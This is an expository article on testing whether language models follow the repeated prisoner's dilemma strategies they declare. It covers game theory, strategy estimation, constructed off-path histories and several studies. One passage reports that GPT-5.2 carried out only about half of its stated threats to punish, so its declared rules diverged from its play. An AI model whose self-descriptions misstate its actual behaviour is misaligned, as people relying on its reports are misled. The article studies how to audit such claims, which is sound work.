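# Testing language models' declared repeated-game strategies on constructed off-path histories

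## Repeated games, rules of play and what a declared rule claims

A declared strategy in a repeated game is a player's own account of the rule it uses to choose its moves. An experimenter can easily get one from a large language model by asking what rule it follows, and the model might answer, "I cooperate unless betrayed twice". Checking the answer is harder, because if both sides cooperate in every round, no betrayal occurs and the record doesn't show whether the model would follow the part after "unless". One way to check that part is to show the model a record of play in which its partner has defected, and compare its next move with the move the declared rule prescribes. The method draws on game theory and on laboratory experiments in economics, where researchers met the same problem with human players.

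### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The usual game for such tests is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cannot communicate choose at the same moment between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, with 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

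When the game is repeated, cooperation can score higher than defection. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses the same four payoffs to work through a case in which the game continues after each round with probability δ, so that it lasts 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until it meets a defection, then defects forever. A player who always cooperates expects 3/(1−δ) points in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). The two totals are equal at δ = 1/2, and cooperation scores higher above that value. With δ = 3/4, the game lasts four rounds on average, and cooperation earns 12 points against 8 for defection. With δ = 1/4, cooperation earns 4 points and defection about 5.3.

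The argument for cooperation requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they knew, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. The argument also requires a threat, because cooperation is worthwhile here due to how the partner would respond to a defection. If the threat works, the partner never has to carry it out.

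### Histories and rules

A history is the record of both players' moves in all rounds so far. The model's move is written first, so (C,D) is a round in which the model cooperated and its partner defected. Each round has four possible outcomes, which gives 4ⁿ possible histories after n rounds, or 1,024 after five rounds and 1,048,576 after ten.

A rule, or strategy, is a function that assigns a move to every possible history. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses a slightly wider definition that is standard in game theory, in which the function assigns to each history a probability for each move, so a rule may include chance ("after a defection, forgive one time in three"). Under either definition, a rule must cover every history. *Repeated Games* gives the example of a plan for a two-round game that covers the opening and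 three of the four possible first-round outcomes, which is not a strategy because it assigns no move after the fourth.

A rule for a five-round game therefore needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 entries, one for each history after which a player might have to move, and a single play of the game uses only five of them. The number of possible rules grows even faster. Even without chance moves, there are 2⁵ = 32 rules for a two-round game and 2²¹, more than two million, for a three-round one. People describe rules in short sentences instead of listing their entries, and game theorists have named a few of the rules that such sentences describe.

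| Rule | What it prescribes | Next move after the partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC (always cooperate) | Cooperate in every round | C |
| ALLD (always defect) | Defect in every round | D |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | D |
| GRIM | Cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for ever | D |
| TF2T (tit-for-two-tats) | Defect only when the partner defected in both of the last two rounds | C |
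| Two-in-a-row trigger | Cooperate until the partner has defected in two consecutive rounds, then defect for ever | C |
| Two-in-total trigger | Cooperate until the partner has defected twice in all, consecutively or not, then defect for ever | C |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | Cooperate first, then cooperate only if both players made the same move in the last round | D |
| T2 | Answer a defection with two rounds of defection, then return to cooperation | D |

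Definitions vary slightly between authors. GRIM in the table is triggered only by the partner's defections, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a defection by either player can trigger GRIM, T2 and their version of the two-in-a-row trigger. The difference matters only when a player slips, making a move its rule does not prescribe. A GRIM player who never slips defects only after its partner has, when GRIM has already been triggered.

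People describe their own play using rules that tolerate a first defection, though such rules may look contrived. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them in games where chance reversed one intended move in eight, and asked them afterwards what strategy they had used. Many reported giving the partner the benefit of the doubt once and defecting only after two or three defections. Their moves were consistent with these reports. In the noisy games whose payoffs could support cooperation, players cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without noise.

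No single rule is plainly the best. A good player could reasonably follow any of several, so an experimenter cannot simply guess which one a capable model follows. TFT came closest to being regarded as the best rule after it won Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament. But the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes simulations of more than 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments, where success depended heavily on the mix of opponents.

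### Rules as small machines

A finite automaton can express a rule compactly and exactly. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, represents a player as a machine with a finite number of internal states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has an output, which is the move the machine makes in that state, and two arrows, which show the next state if the partner cooperates and if the partner defects.

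TFT needs two states. The machine starts in the first state, where it cooperates until the partner defects. It then moves to the second state, where it defects until a single cooperative move by the partner returns it to the first.

The two-in-total trigger needs three states, named Zero, One and Two after the number of defections so far. The machine starts in Zero and cooperates. When the partner defects, it moves to One, where it still cooperates and stays until the partner defects again. That second defection moves it to Two, where it defects and stays whatever the partner does. The two-in-a-row trigger differs by a single arrow, because the partner's cooperation in One returns the machine to Zero.

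A machine with few states can have a very long memory. The two-in-total trigger may defect in round 100 because of what the partner did in rounds 2 and 99. The "memory-one" rules common in research on the game look only at the previous round. Five probabilities of cooperating fully describe such a rule, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. No memory-one rule can express "unless betrayed twice", because after a round that ended (C,D), the two-in-total trigger cooperates if that was the partner's first defection and defects if it was the second, even though the previous round is the same in both cases.

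(Some rules are beyond any finite machine. "Cooperate while the partner has cooperated at least as often as it has defected" requires a count that can grow without limit. In a game with a fixed maximum length the difficulty disappears.)

### The cooperative path and the histories off it

Take a game that has run for five rounds with both players cooperating throughout:

(C,C), (C,C), (C,C), (C,C), (C,C)

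This is the cooperative path, one of the 1,024 possible five-round histories. Any two rules in the table other than ALLD produce it when they play each other, and all eight of these rules prescribe cooperation again in round six. Economists call these rules observationally equivalent on this path.

Now change the partner's last move:

(C,C), (C,C), (C,C), (C,C), (C,D)

This is an off-path history, one that would not have arisen if the players had continued to play naturally. Four of the eight rules (TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2) prescribe defection in round six, and the other four (ALLC, TF2T and the two triggers) prescribe cooperation. A model that has declared "I cooperate unless betrayed twice" ought to cooperate here, so defecting would be evidence against its declaration. Cooperating would be weaker evidence for it, because a model that never retaliates would also cooperate. If the partner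 also defects in round four and the model has still cooperated in all five rounds, ALLC prescribes cooperation in round six, while the three rules that wait for a second defection prescribe defection.

Whether a history is off the path depends on who is playing. A record full of defections is normal against a partner who defects habitually, but between two cooperators even a single defection is off the path, as is anything either would do in response.

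Rubinstein concludes from this that two GRIM players facing each other would each do better to remove the state in which they punish, if keeping a state reduces their payoff even slightly. Both machines stay in their first state forever, so neither uses the punishment state. Removing it turns GRIM into ALLC and leaves the sequence of moves unchanged. A long record of cooperation therefore does not show whether a player can retaliate.

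### What a declaration claims

Taken as a rule, "I cooperate unless betrayed twice" implies what the model would do after every history the game allows, nearly all of which never occurred. For example, it implies that the model would have cooperated in round six if the partner had defected once, in round five, and that it would have defected after some pattern of two defections. The rule can sound like a summary of past conduct, but past moves show whether it holds only for the few histories that play reached.

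The other entries matter to anyone who deals with the model. In the game with δ = 3/4, steady cooperation is worth 12 points. A partner who understands the declaration as the two-in-total trigger would expect one defection to go unpunished. The partner could take 5 points in the first round, cooperate from then on, and expect 5 + 3 × 3 = 14. If the model in fact plays GRIM, that defection ends cooperation for good and the partner can expect at most 8. If the model plays ALLC, the partner could have defected in every round and expected 20. The model makes the same moves in all three cases until the partner first defects.

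A user who lets a model bargain or trade on their behalf also has an interest in the unobserved part of the rule, because it determines whether others can exploit the model and whether the model will abandon a useful relationship over one misunderstanding. Auditors, who examine a system before others rely on it, need to know whether the model's description of itself can serve as evidence about situations nobody has yet seen. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) suggests that simulated games of this kind could inform the auditing of language models, but the three models in the study played against opponents that defected at random, which is different from checking a stated rule.

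Most research on language models in repeated games has recorded what happened in particular matches. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They asked each of five models for its move in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round, fifty times per question. From the answers they could calculate how each model would fare against opponents it had never met, which is the advantage of having a model's rule rather than a record of its matches. However, their main experiment gave the model only the last round, so it cannot test a declaration that contains the word "twice". A further experiment supplied the last two rounds, which is enough to identify TF2T but not the two-in-total trigger, whose two defections may be far apart.

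Human judgement is a poor substitute for such questions. In the experiment *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people built simple machine models to fit records of play, and when several rules fitted a record equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes. Someone who reads a long run of mutual cooperation may well infer a threat that the moves give no evidence for, and a declaration that mentions retaliation makes this mistake easier to make.

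The model may also have no complete rule. Human players often plan the first few rounds and improvise after that, and a model might do something similar, producing a tidy sentence when asked for its rule. Defining a rule as a complete plan makes the declaration precise enough to be wrong, without assuming that the model has such a plan.

A test of a declared rule has five steps. First, the experimenter formalises the declaration as a function or machine that gives a move for every history, settling whatever the declaration leaves open with the model or by stated convention. Second, the experimenter constructs off-path histories on which the declared rule and at least one rival rule that fits the moves seen so far prescribe different moves. Third, the experimenter injects each history, either by presenting it to the model as the record of its game or by having a scripted partner produce it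 live. Fourth, the experimenter scores the model's replies against the moves that the declared rule and its rivals prescribe, allowing for occasional slips. Fifth, the experimenter interprets the result. A model may depart from its declared rule because the declaration was false, because it misread the history or because it doubted that the game was real.

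## Why cooperative play cannot confirm a declared rule

If a model declares "I cooperate unless betrayed twice" and then cooperates for fifty rounds with a cooperative partner, its moves fit tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation just as well as the declared rule. The formula economists use to infer rules from moves shows that another fifty such rounds would not distinguish these rules.

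### Equal likelihoods on the cooperative path

The cooperative rules cannot be told apart on a cooperative path, however long it is. ALLC, TFT, GRIM, TF2T, WSLS, T2, and the two-in-a-row and two-in-total triggers all prescribe cooperation until somebody defects, so they agree in every round of the path.

Real players slip, so a statistical comparison of rules has to allow for moves that no rule prescribed. The usual tool is the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011. It estimates what share of a group of players follows each rule on a fixed list. The method assumes that each player follows one rule and departs from it in any given round with probability γ, the slip rate. If a player's moves over T rounds agree with rule k in m of them, the probability of those moves under rule k is

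L(k) = (1 − γ)^m × γ^(T − m)

Each round's comparison uses the actual history up to that round, so a single slip does not make every later move a mismatch.

On the cooperative path, m equals T for all six rules, so each has the likelihood (1 − γ)^T. With a slip rate of 0.03, the probability of ten cooperative rounds is about 0.74 under each rule, including TFT, GRIM and ALLC, and the probability of a hundred is about 0.05. The likelihood ratio between any two rules is always 1, so an observer who began by thinking TFT twice as likely as GRIM should still think so after the hundredth round.

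For a group of players, SFEM gives each rule k a share πₖ and looks for the shares and the slip rate that maximise

Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Lᵢ(k) )

where i runs over the players and k over the rules. Suppose the list contains the six cooperative rules and ALLD. For a player who never left the cooperative path, the inner sum is

(1 − γ)^T × (π_ALLC + π_TFT + π_GRIM + π_TF2T + π_WSLS + π_T2) + γ^T × π_ALLD

Cooperative rounds rule out ALLD, whose likelihood at this slip rate falls below one in a million after four rounds, and a long clean record indicates that slips are rare. But the likelihood of a cooperative record depends on the shares of the six cooperative strategies only through their total. If that total is 0.9, a group with 90 per cent TFT players has the same likelihood as one with 90 per cent ALLC players, or with any mixture of the six, so the record cannot distinguish between them.

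The round of the first defection does not distinguish the rules either. If the model defects after a run of mutual cooperation, the move is a slip under all six rules and lowers each likelihood by the same factor. If the partner defects, the model chose its own move before seeing the defection. Differences can appear only from the next round on, and some pairs of rules take longer to separate. TFT and GRIM, for example, both prescribe defection for as long as the partner keeps defecting, so a record can contain many defections and still leave them tied. They differ only after the partner cooperates again, when TFT returns to cooperation and GRIM does not.

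SFEM also selects only from the rules on its list. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated players who forgave some defections at random and found that, when the list had no such rule, SFEM classified them as following tit-for-three-tats, which defects only after three defections in a row. SFEM would likewise misclassify a model that followed the two-in-total trigger if the researcher had not listed that rule.

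### GPT-5.2 against human partners

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report an experiment in which a language model both stated rules and played many rounds. They recruited 234 people at two British university laboratories. Of these, 180 played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and the other 54 played against each other. Each person played seven games, and after every round the game continued with probability 0.8, which gives an average length of five rounds. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing.

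Among the people who faced the model, 54 could not communicate with it, 72 chatted with it before the first round of each game, and 54 chatted with it before every round. The model started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

People cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent with a chat before the game and 85 per cent with a chat before every round. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 90 per cent of games on average in every condition and rarely defected first. The human defected first in 99.6 per cent of the games without chat in which cooperation broke down.

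With so much cooperation, few rounds could distinguish one rule from another. Anwar and Georgalos counted the rounds that came after a defection in the same game, the only ones in which the cooperative rules on their list could prescribe different actions. These rounds made up 46.5 per cent of all rounds without chat and about 16 per cent in both chat conditions. Each person played thirty rounds, so with chat only about five were potentially informative. The shares were lower in the last three games, at 33 per cent without chat and 13 to 15 per cent with it.

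Even 46.5 per cent overstates how well the no-chat games could distinguish TFT from GRIM. An estimated 40 per cent of the people in that condition played ALLD, and against a partner who always defects, TFT and GRIM prescribe the same move in every round.

SFEM gave the following estimates for GPT-5.2. The list had six rules, and ALLD received no weight in any condition.

| | No chat | Chat before the game | Chat before every round |
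|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that followed a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Estimated share of TFT | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Estimated share of GRIM | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Estimated share of ALLC | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Estimated share of WSLS | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Estimated share of T2 | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Estimated slip rate | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

In the table, the same version of GPT-5.2 is estimated to have nearly always played TFT without chat, split evenly between TFT and GRIM after an opening chat, and hardly ever played GRIM when it could chat throughout. Anwar and Georgalos attribute this variation to the histories the model encountered, since GPT-5.2 responds to what its partner does and people behaved very differently across the conditions. The estimates are also imprecise, with the 47 per cent figure having a standard error of about 10 points and a 95 per cent interval from 28 to 66.

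The model may also have changed its rule, punishing for longer after saying that it would. GPT-5.2 announced GRIM in 17 per cent of its messages before a game but in under 2 per cent when it could chat before every round, and the estimated share of GRIM was also lower with chat before every round. Separating this explanation from the researchers' own would require giving the model the same history of moves in both conditions, which ordinary play does not do.

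The results for the human players have the same weakness. When people could chat before every round, SFEM classified 40 per cent of those facing GPT-5.2 as ALLC and none as TFT. Among those facing another person, it classified 15 per cent as ALLC and 40 per cent as TFT. The paper concludes that people reciprocate with humans and cooperate unconditionally with the AI, but GPT-5.2 gave them few occasions to retaliate. When cooperation broke down in the games with repeated chat, the human had defected first 95 per cent of the time. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the estimates identify a rule consistent with a person's play, which may not be the rule that person would follow after a defection.

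### Agreement with a stated rule

GPT-5.2 stated tit-for-tat (TFT) in about 51 per cent of its messages in both chat conditions. The researchers identified these statements with a fixed set of word-matching patterns, counting everything one side wrote in one chat as a single message. When the model stated TFT in a chat before a round, its move in that round matched the rule in 390 of 436 cases (89.4 per cent).

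The 89.4 per cent is impressive only if a model with a different rule would have scored lower. The chats before a game show this most clearly, because the next move is the opening one, when there is no history to respond to. Statements of TFT, counting both the model's and the humans', matched that move in 95.9 per cent of cases, but a player who intended never to retaliate would have matched it just as well. Players who promised conditional cooperation in the opening chat cooperated in the first round 94.3 per cent of the time, and players who made no such promise cooperated equally often.

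GPT-5.2 scored higher still, 196 out of 198, on statements that made its cooperation conditional without specifying how it would respond to a defection. The researchers had set aside another 24 such statements because the partner had just defected and the wording did not determine what the model should do next. This was reasonable, but it removed every case in which the condition had failed.

Scoring whole games reduces the problem but does not remove it. When players stated tit-for-tat (TFT) in an opening chat, 95.8 per cent of the 1,092 rounds that followed agreed with the rule. In that condition, about 84 per cent of all rounds came before any defection could affect the move TFT prescribed. At that rate, a player who cooperated until the first defection and then did the opposite of TFT in every later round would agree with TFT in about 84 per cent of rounds. A player who chose at random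 after the first defection would agree in about 92 per cent.

One of the paper's figures covers only behaviour after a defection. In the games with chat before every round, players defected in half of the 108 cases in which they threatened punishment and their partner had defected in the previous round. By comparison, players who promised conditional cooperation kept the promise in 98.1 per cent of the 423 cases in which the partner had just cooperated or the game was starting.

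The paper's abstract attributes the unfulfilled threats to participants, but the 108 cases combine the humans' threats with the model's. Each side wrote 849 messages in this condition. GPT-5.2 made threats in 64.1 per cent of its messages (about 544) and the humans in 1.6 per cent (about 14), so at least 94 of the 108 cases must be the model's. Even if all 14 human threats are among the 108, GPT-5.2 carried out between 40 and 54 of its 94, or 43 to 57 per cent. The finding is mainly about the model, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the AI follows the rule it states.

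GPT-5.2 may have broken its word less than half the time. The partner defected first, then the two players chatted and GPT-5.2 made its threat, and then it made the move that the researchers scored. The threat may have referred to the next defection, as in "if you do that again, I will defect too", which is consistent with cooperating immediately. The partner may also have apologised or proposed a fresh start. When no chat was possible, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, which suggests that chatting often led it not to retaliate.

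The 46 moves that did not match a statement of TFT may come largely from the same rounds as the unfulfilled threats. If so, the overall agreement of 89.4 per cent combines near-perfect agreement after cooperation with much lower agreement after defection, and only the agreement after defection helps show whether the model follows TFT.

### When moves do reveal the rule

A direct check on SFEM requires players whose rules the researcher already knows. In *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette had people write their rules down. People first played ordinary games. They then specified a plan while still choosing each move by hand, and could revise it between games after seeing what it would have done. In the final phase, the plan determined their moves and they earned money from the results, which gave them a reason to specify a plan they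 wanted to follow. The basic plan was a memory-one rule without chance moves, and some sessions also offered a menu that included rules with longer memories.

The researchers could then compare the shares of the rules people had specified with the shares SFEM inferred from the moves those people chose by hand. The table shows this comparison for four of the treatments, limited to five common rules. The reward is what each player earned from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection paid 25.

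| Continuation probability and reward | Cooperation while plans were being specified | TFT, specified and estimated | GRIM, specified and estimated | ALLC, specified and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, reward 32 | 21% | 12%, 13% | 13%, 10% | 2%, 0% |
| 9/10, reward 32 | 53% | 50%, 50% | 22%, 11% | 2%, 9% |
| 1/2, reward 48 | 59% | 22%, 13% | 42%, 48% | 4%, 6% |
| 3/4, reward 48 | 77% | 36%, 13% | 41%, 56% | 9%, 17% |

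The estimated share of TFT was close to the specified share in the two treatments with the least cooperation and furthest from it in the treatment with the most. In the most cooperative treatment, the three cooperative rules together made up 86 per cent of both the plans and the SFEM estimate. The estimate matched the total but divided it differently among the rules, an error to expect when the likelihood depends on little besides the total.

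The lack of informative rounds may be only part of the explanation. Dal Bó and Fréchette also simulated a thousand experiments of the same size for each treatment, with artificial players who followed known rules but made random errors. In the most cooperative treatment, the estimates of TFT were right on average and had a standard deviation of only 5 points, far less than the 23-point gap in the real data. Some people may have specified TFT and then punished for longer than it allows. Real errors may also be less evenly spread than simulated ones, and so produce fewer useful histories.

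In another of their simulations, a single player can be enough. The player followed GRIM but made an error in one round out of ten, and the opponent cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. As the number of games grew, SFEM's estimate for GRIM approached the true value of 100 per cent. The random opponent eventually produced every kind of history, including those in which it defected and then cooperated again, after which GRIM and TFT prescribe different actions. This matters for tests of language models, which usually concern one model's rule and have no population to average over.

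### Noise as a source of defections

Random errors can also take cooperative players off the cooperative path. In Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, a computer reversed one intended move in eight, so two players who always meant to cooperate would get through eight rounds without a defection only about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers point out that such errors make rules easier to distinguish because more histories occur. They tested this on simulated groups of sixty players, each playing four noisy games, and SFEM estimated the share of players using each rule to within about 4 percentage points.

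Adding noise changes the game, and people change their rules to suit it. They were more tolerant of a first defection in the noisy games, and their estimated rules were also more lenient. With payoffs held fixed, the SFEM estimate of the share playing TF2T was zero without noise, 24 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 20 per cent when it reversed one in eight. A researcher who added noise to identify the rules people follow in the noiseless game would have concluded that about a fifth of them play TF2T, when almost nobody did.

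A language model could respond in the same way. If the instructions mention random errors, "I cooperate unless betrayed twice" might be its rule for a noisy game, and readers could infer little from it about what the model would do when every defection is deliberate.

Noise is also a slow way to reach any particular history. The two-in-total and two-in-a-row triggers first disagree after a record such as

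(C,C), (C,D), (C,C), (C,D)

where the partner has defected twice, but not in consecutive rounds. If both players intend to cooperate throughout and chance reverses one move in eight, this exact record arises in about one game in 143. Reducing the noise to one move in sixteen, to stay closer to the original game, makes it rarer still, at about one game in 377. An experimenter who writes the four rounds out can put them to the model in every trial, without telling it that anyone's moves are subject to error.

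## Turning a declaration into an exact rule

Before choosing test histories, an experimenter has to work out what the declared rule prescribes on them. The declaration "I cooperate unless betrayed twice" is too ambiguous for this, because it fits at least three of the rules described earlier.

| Reading | When the model starts to defect | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| TF2T | After the partner has defected in two consecutive rounds | After the partner next cooperates |
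| Two-in-a-row trigger | After the partner has defected in two consecutive rounds | Never |
| Two-in-total trigger | After the partner's second defection, however long after the first | Never |

Under all three readings, a first defection goes unpunished. They differ on whether a cooperative round between two defections cancels the first, and on whether the partner can ever end the punishment. Part of the difficulty is that "unless" implies a change after two betrayals without specifying how long it lasts. The sentence could also mean that the model defects once after every second betrayal and then restarts its count.

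Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, treat tolerance and forgiveness as separate properties of the ten rules that 394 students chose from in their experiment. The researchers call a rule lenient if it does not punish the partner's first defection. They also record whether it relents, meaning that after punishing, it eventually returns to cooperation if the partner cooperates. TF2T and Lenient Grim 2, a version of the two-in-a-row trigger, are both lenient, but only TF2T relents. The phrase "betrayed twice" describes a lenient rule but does not specify whether it relents.

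### What else the sentence leaves open

A declaration that doesn't state the first move doesn't necessarily imply cooperation, even though nobody has defected yet. Gill and Rosokha's list includes two rules that defect in the first round and then follow TFT or GRIM. A player could describe either rule by how it responds to the partner and leave out the opening.

"Betrayed" is also vague. Suppose the model cooperates in rounds one and two, the partner defects in both, and the model punishes by defecting in round three. If the partner defects again in round three, TF2T prescribes another defection in round four. But a model that counts a defection as a betrayal only if it cooperated in that round would find one betrayal in the last two rounds, and would cooperate.

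The model's own defections raise a similar problem, because a partner may defect only to retaliate. A description can easily omit whether a strategy takes its own past moves into account. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote strategies for games with several players. GPT-5.4 Mini's program for a game about contributing to a shared fund cooperates if at least half the players, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. In a group of four, it therefore needs one cooperating opponent if it cooperated in that round, but two if it defected. The summary at the top of the program does not mention this difference.

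A model could sincerely declare that it cooperates unless betrayed but leave out that it intends to defect in a known last round. Willis and colleagues asked each model for selfish strategies and for strategies that put the group first, using four synonyms for each attitude. The selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round. Most of the group-minded ones did not, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's often did in two of the three games.

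The sentence leaves five points open: how to open, how to count betrayals, how to treat the model's own defections, how long to punish and what to do in the last round. If each point has only two possible answers, the sentence could mean any of 32 exact rules.

### Prose, menus, tables and code

How the experimenter asks for the rule affects how many of these points the answer settles. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) compare the methods economists have used with human players. Restrictive methods are easier to explain, and their answers are easier to analyse. But players learn from them which behaviours are possible, and the researcher must choose the strategies in advance.

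Asking for a declaration in free prose steers the model's answer the least, but also leaves the rule least specified. The model can say that it "usually" forgives, or mention a consideration that the experimenter had not thought of. But the experimenter has to interpret the answer, and may settle on one reading without noticing that others were possible.

A player who chooses from a menu ends up with an exact rule, but it may be the researcher's rule rather than the player's own. Gill and Rosokha's ten options include TF2T and Lenient Grim 2 but not the two-in-total trigger, so a player who counted every defection would have had to choose a different rule. A model could also choose a complete plan without ever having considered what to do after a second defection. The students could at least learn what the options meant, because they had three minutes to read the descriptions and five minutes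 to play pairs of rules against each other, and they tried about 16 pairs on average. An experimenter who offers a model a menu should describe the rules without their famous names, shuffle them, and include "none of these".

In a table of contingencies, the player enters a move for each listed history. The short version has five rows, which is enough for a memory-one rule but not for a rule that depends on something happening "twice". Romero and Rosokha used a more flexible form that let people write their own if-then rules and give a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed move. They required a rule for the first round and a default for anything the other rules did not cover, so every history had a response. However, a default can record an exact response to a case the player never considered separately. In one of the paper's examples, a player has written rules for three of the four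 possible outcomes of the previous round, and the default of 77 per cent cooperation covers the fourth, in which the player cooperated and the partner defected.

Most of the strategies people built with this form involved chance, so a form that accepted only C or D would have misrepresented them. Some of that chance may have arisen because rules in the main sessions could depend only on the previous round. In further sessions without this limit, people used fewer one-round rules with chance and more deterministic rules that depended on earlier rounds. Under the limit, for example, a player following the two-in-total trigger might reasonably enter 50 per cent in the single row for (C,D), because their move after that outcome depends on earlier rounds.

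A longer table avoids this but grows quickly. If the rule involves no chance, it determines the model's own moves, and only the partner's moves can vary. A five-round game then needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 rows instead of 341, but these omit every history in which the model has departed from its rule. Filling in the table is also much like taking the test, so a model that has just entered C for some history may repeat that answer later to be consistent. The experimenter can avoid this by copying the conversation right after the model declares its rule, then using one copy for the table and another for the test.

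Code specifies a strategy most completely, because a working program returns a move for every history it receives. Whoever writes the program has to settle every point the declaration left open.

### Who translates the prose into code

Researchers who want programs from language models often ask for prose first. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o then translated both models' strategies into Python, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the comparison. When a program had a bug, the researchers fixed it by hand if the intended behavior was clear. Otherwise they deleted the strategy and generated a new one.

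This was a sensible way to compare the attitudes, but it would be a risky way to pin down what one model had declared. If Claude used "twice" to mean any two betrayals and ChatGPT-4o took it to mean two in a row, the program would follow ChatGPT-4o's reading and run without error. Repairs by hand also bring in the researchers' reading, and deletion may remove the strategies that are hardest to express. The researchers checked that the aggressive strategies defected more than the others on average, but such a check would not detect a misread "twice".

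In the 2026 study, each model translated its own prose into a Python program in a second call. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and they produced 9,216 strategies. The researchers discarded a program only if it was not valid Python or failed when run on sample histories. This was rare, and when it happened they asked for a new program from the same prose. They kept programs with wrong strategic logic because they wanted to study what the models would produce. The prompt for the prose asked exactly when the strategy cooperates and what it does in the first and last rounds, which closes two of the usual gaps.

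Using the same model for both steps avoids relying on another model's interpretation, but the second call still has to decide whatever the first left open, and could decide differently on another attempt. One of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs defects permanently once fewer than half of its opponents have cooperated in two consecutive rounds. The summary at the top of the program mentions "cooldowns" after rounds of low cooperation, which suggests a temporary response. A programmer working from the summary alone would probably have left out the permanent defection.

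Code that runs can still be wrong. Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024), in *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o translate descriptions of games into formal logic. The syntax was correct in 98 per cent of cases and the meaning in 88 per cent. Models have since become much better at programming, which reduces such mistakes but does not resolve ambiguity in the declaration itself. If a declared strategy responds to two betrayals without saying whether they must be consecutive, even a perfect programmer would have to decide.

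A model could check the code against the prose, but most of the evidence that models read such programs well comes from easy cases. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Because the partner never defects, a model could answer correctly without understanding how a program responds to defection.

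A program that counts a partner's moves can go wrong if it doesn't reset the count before each match. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving Fortran programs from Robert Axelrod's second tournament because they thought rewriting them from partial descriptions would introduce errors. One entry, Champion, counts the partner's cooperative moves. Its program never set the count to zero, so moves from one match could carry over into the next, which no description of the strategy mentions. Champion came second in the original tournament and twelfth in the reproduction, which used a corrected version. The researchers could not determine whether the bug had affected the original result. A program for the two-in-total trigger needs a similar counter, and the same mistake would make it punish a new partner for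 a previous partner's defections.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) leaves strategies in prose instead of translating them into code, and uses a language model to apply them in a game where one player decides whether to share a sum of money. One strategy begins, "I will treat you as you would treat me", and the model has to work out what this implies for a particular recipient. In a repeated game, the judging model would have to resolve the strategy's ambiguity separately at each history, perhaps inconsistently.

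It is better to have two translators write programs independently and then compare the programs' moves. The 2026 study ran its programs on all 5,461 possible records of opponents' play in a seven-round game with four players; with a single partner, there are only 127. If the two programs ever give different moves, one program has a mistake or the declaration is still ambiguous.

### Classifying declarations after the fact

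Sometimes the declaration comes from an old transcript, and nobody can ask the model what it meant. Anwar and Georgalos had the same problem with the chat messages in their experiment, and wrote a codebook for sorting each message into one of nine categories. Six are the rules in their statistical analysis. The other three are for messages with no identifiable rule, for other rules, and for conditional rules whose response to defection is unstated.

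A message counts as GRIM only if it makes the punishment explicitly permanent, and as TFT only if it specifies a response in the following round. "I'll switch to B next round and stay there", where B means defect, is therefore GRIM. A promise to cooperate as long as the partner does goes into the unstated category, which held 28 per cent of GPT-5.2's messages before a game and 26 per cent of those before individual rounds. Classifying these messages as TFT or GRIM would have assigned the model a rule that was not in its messages.

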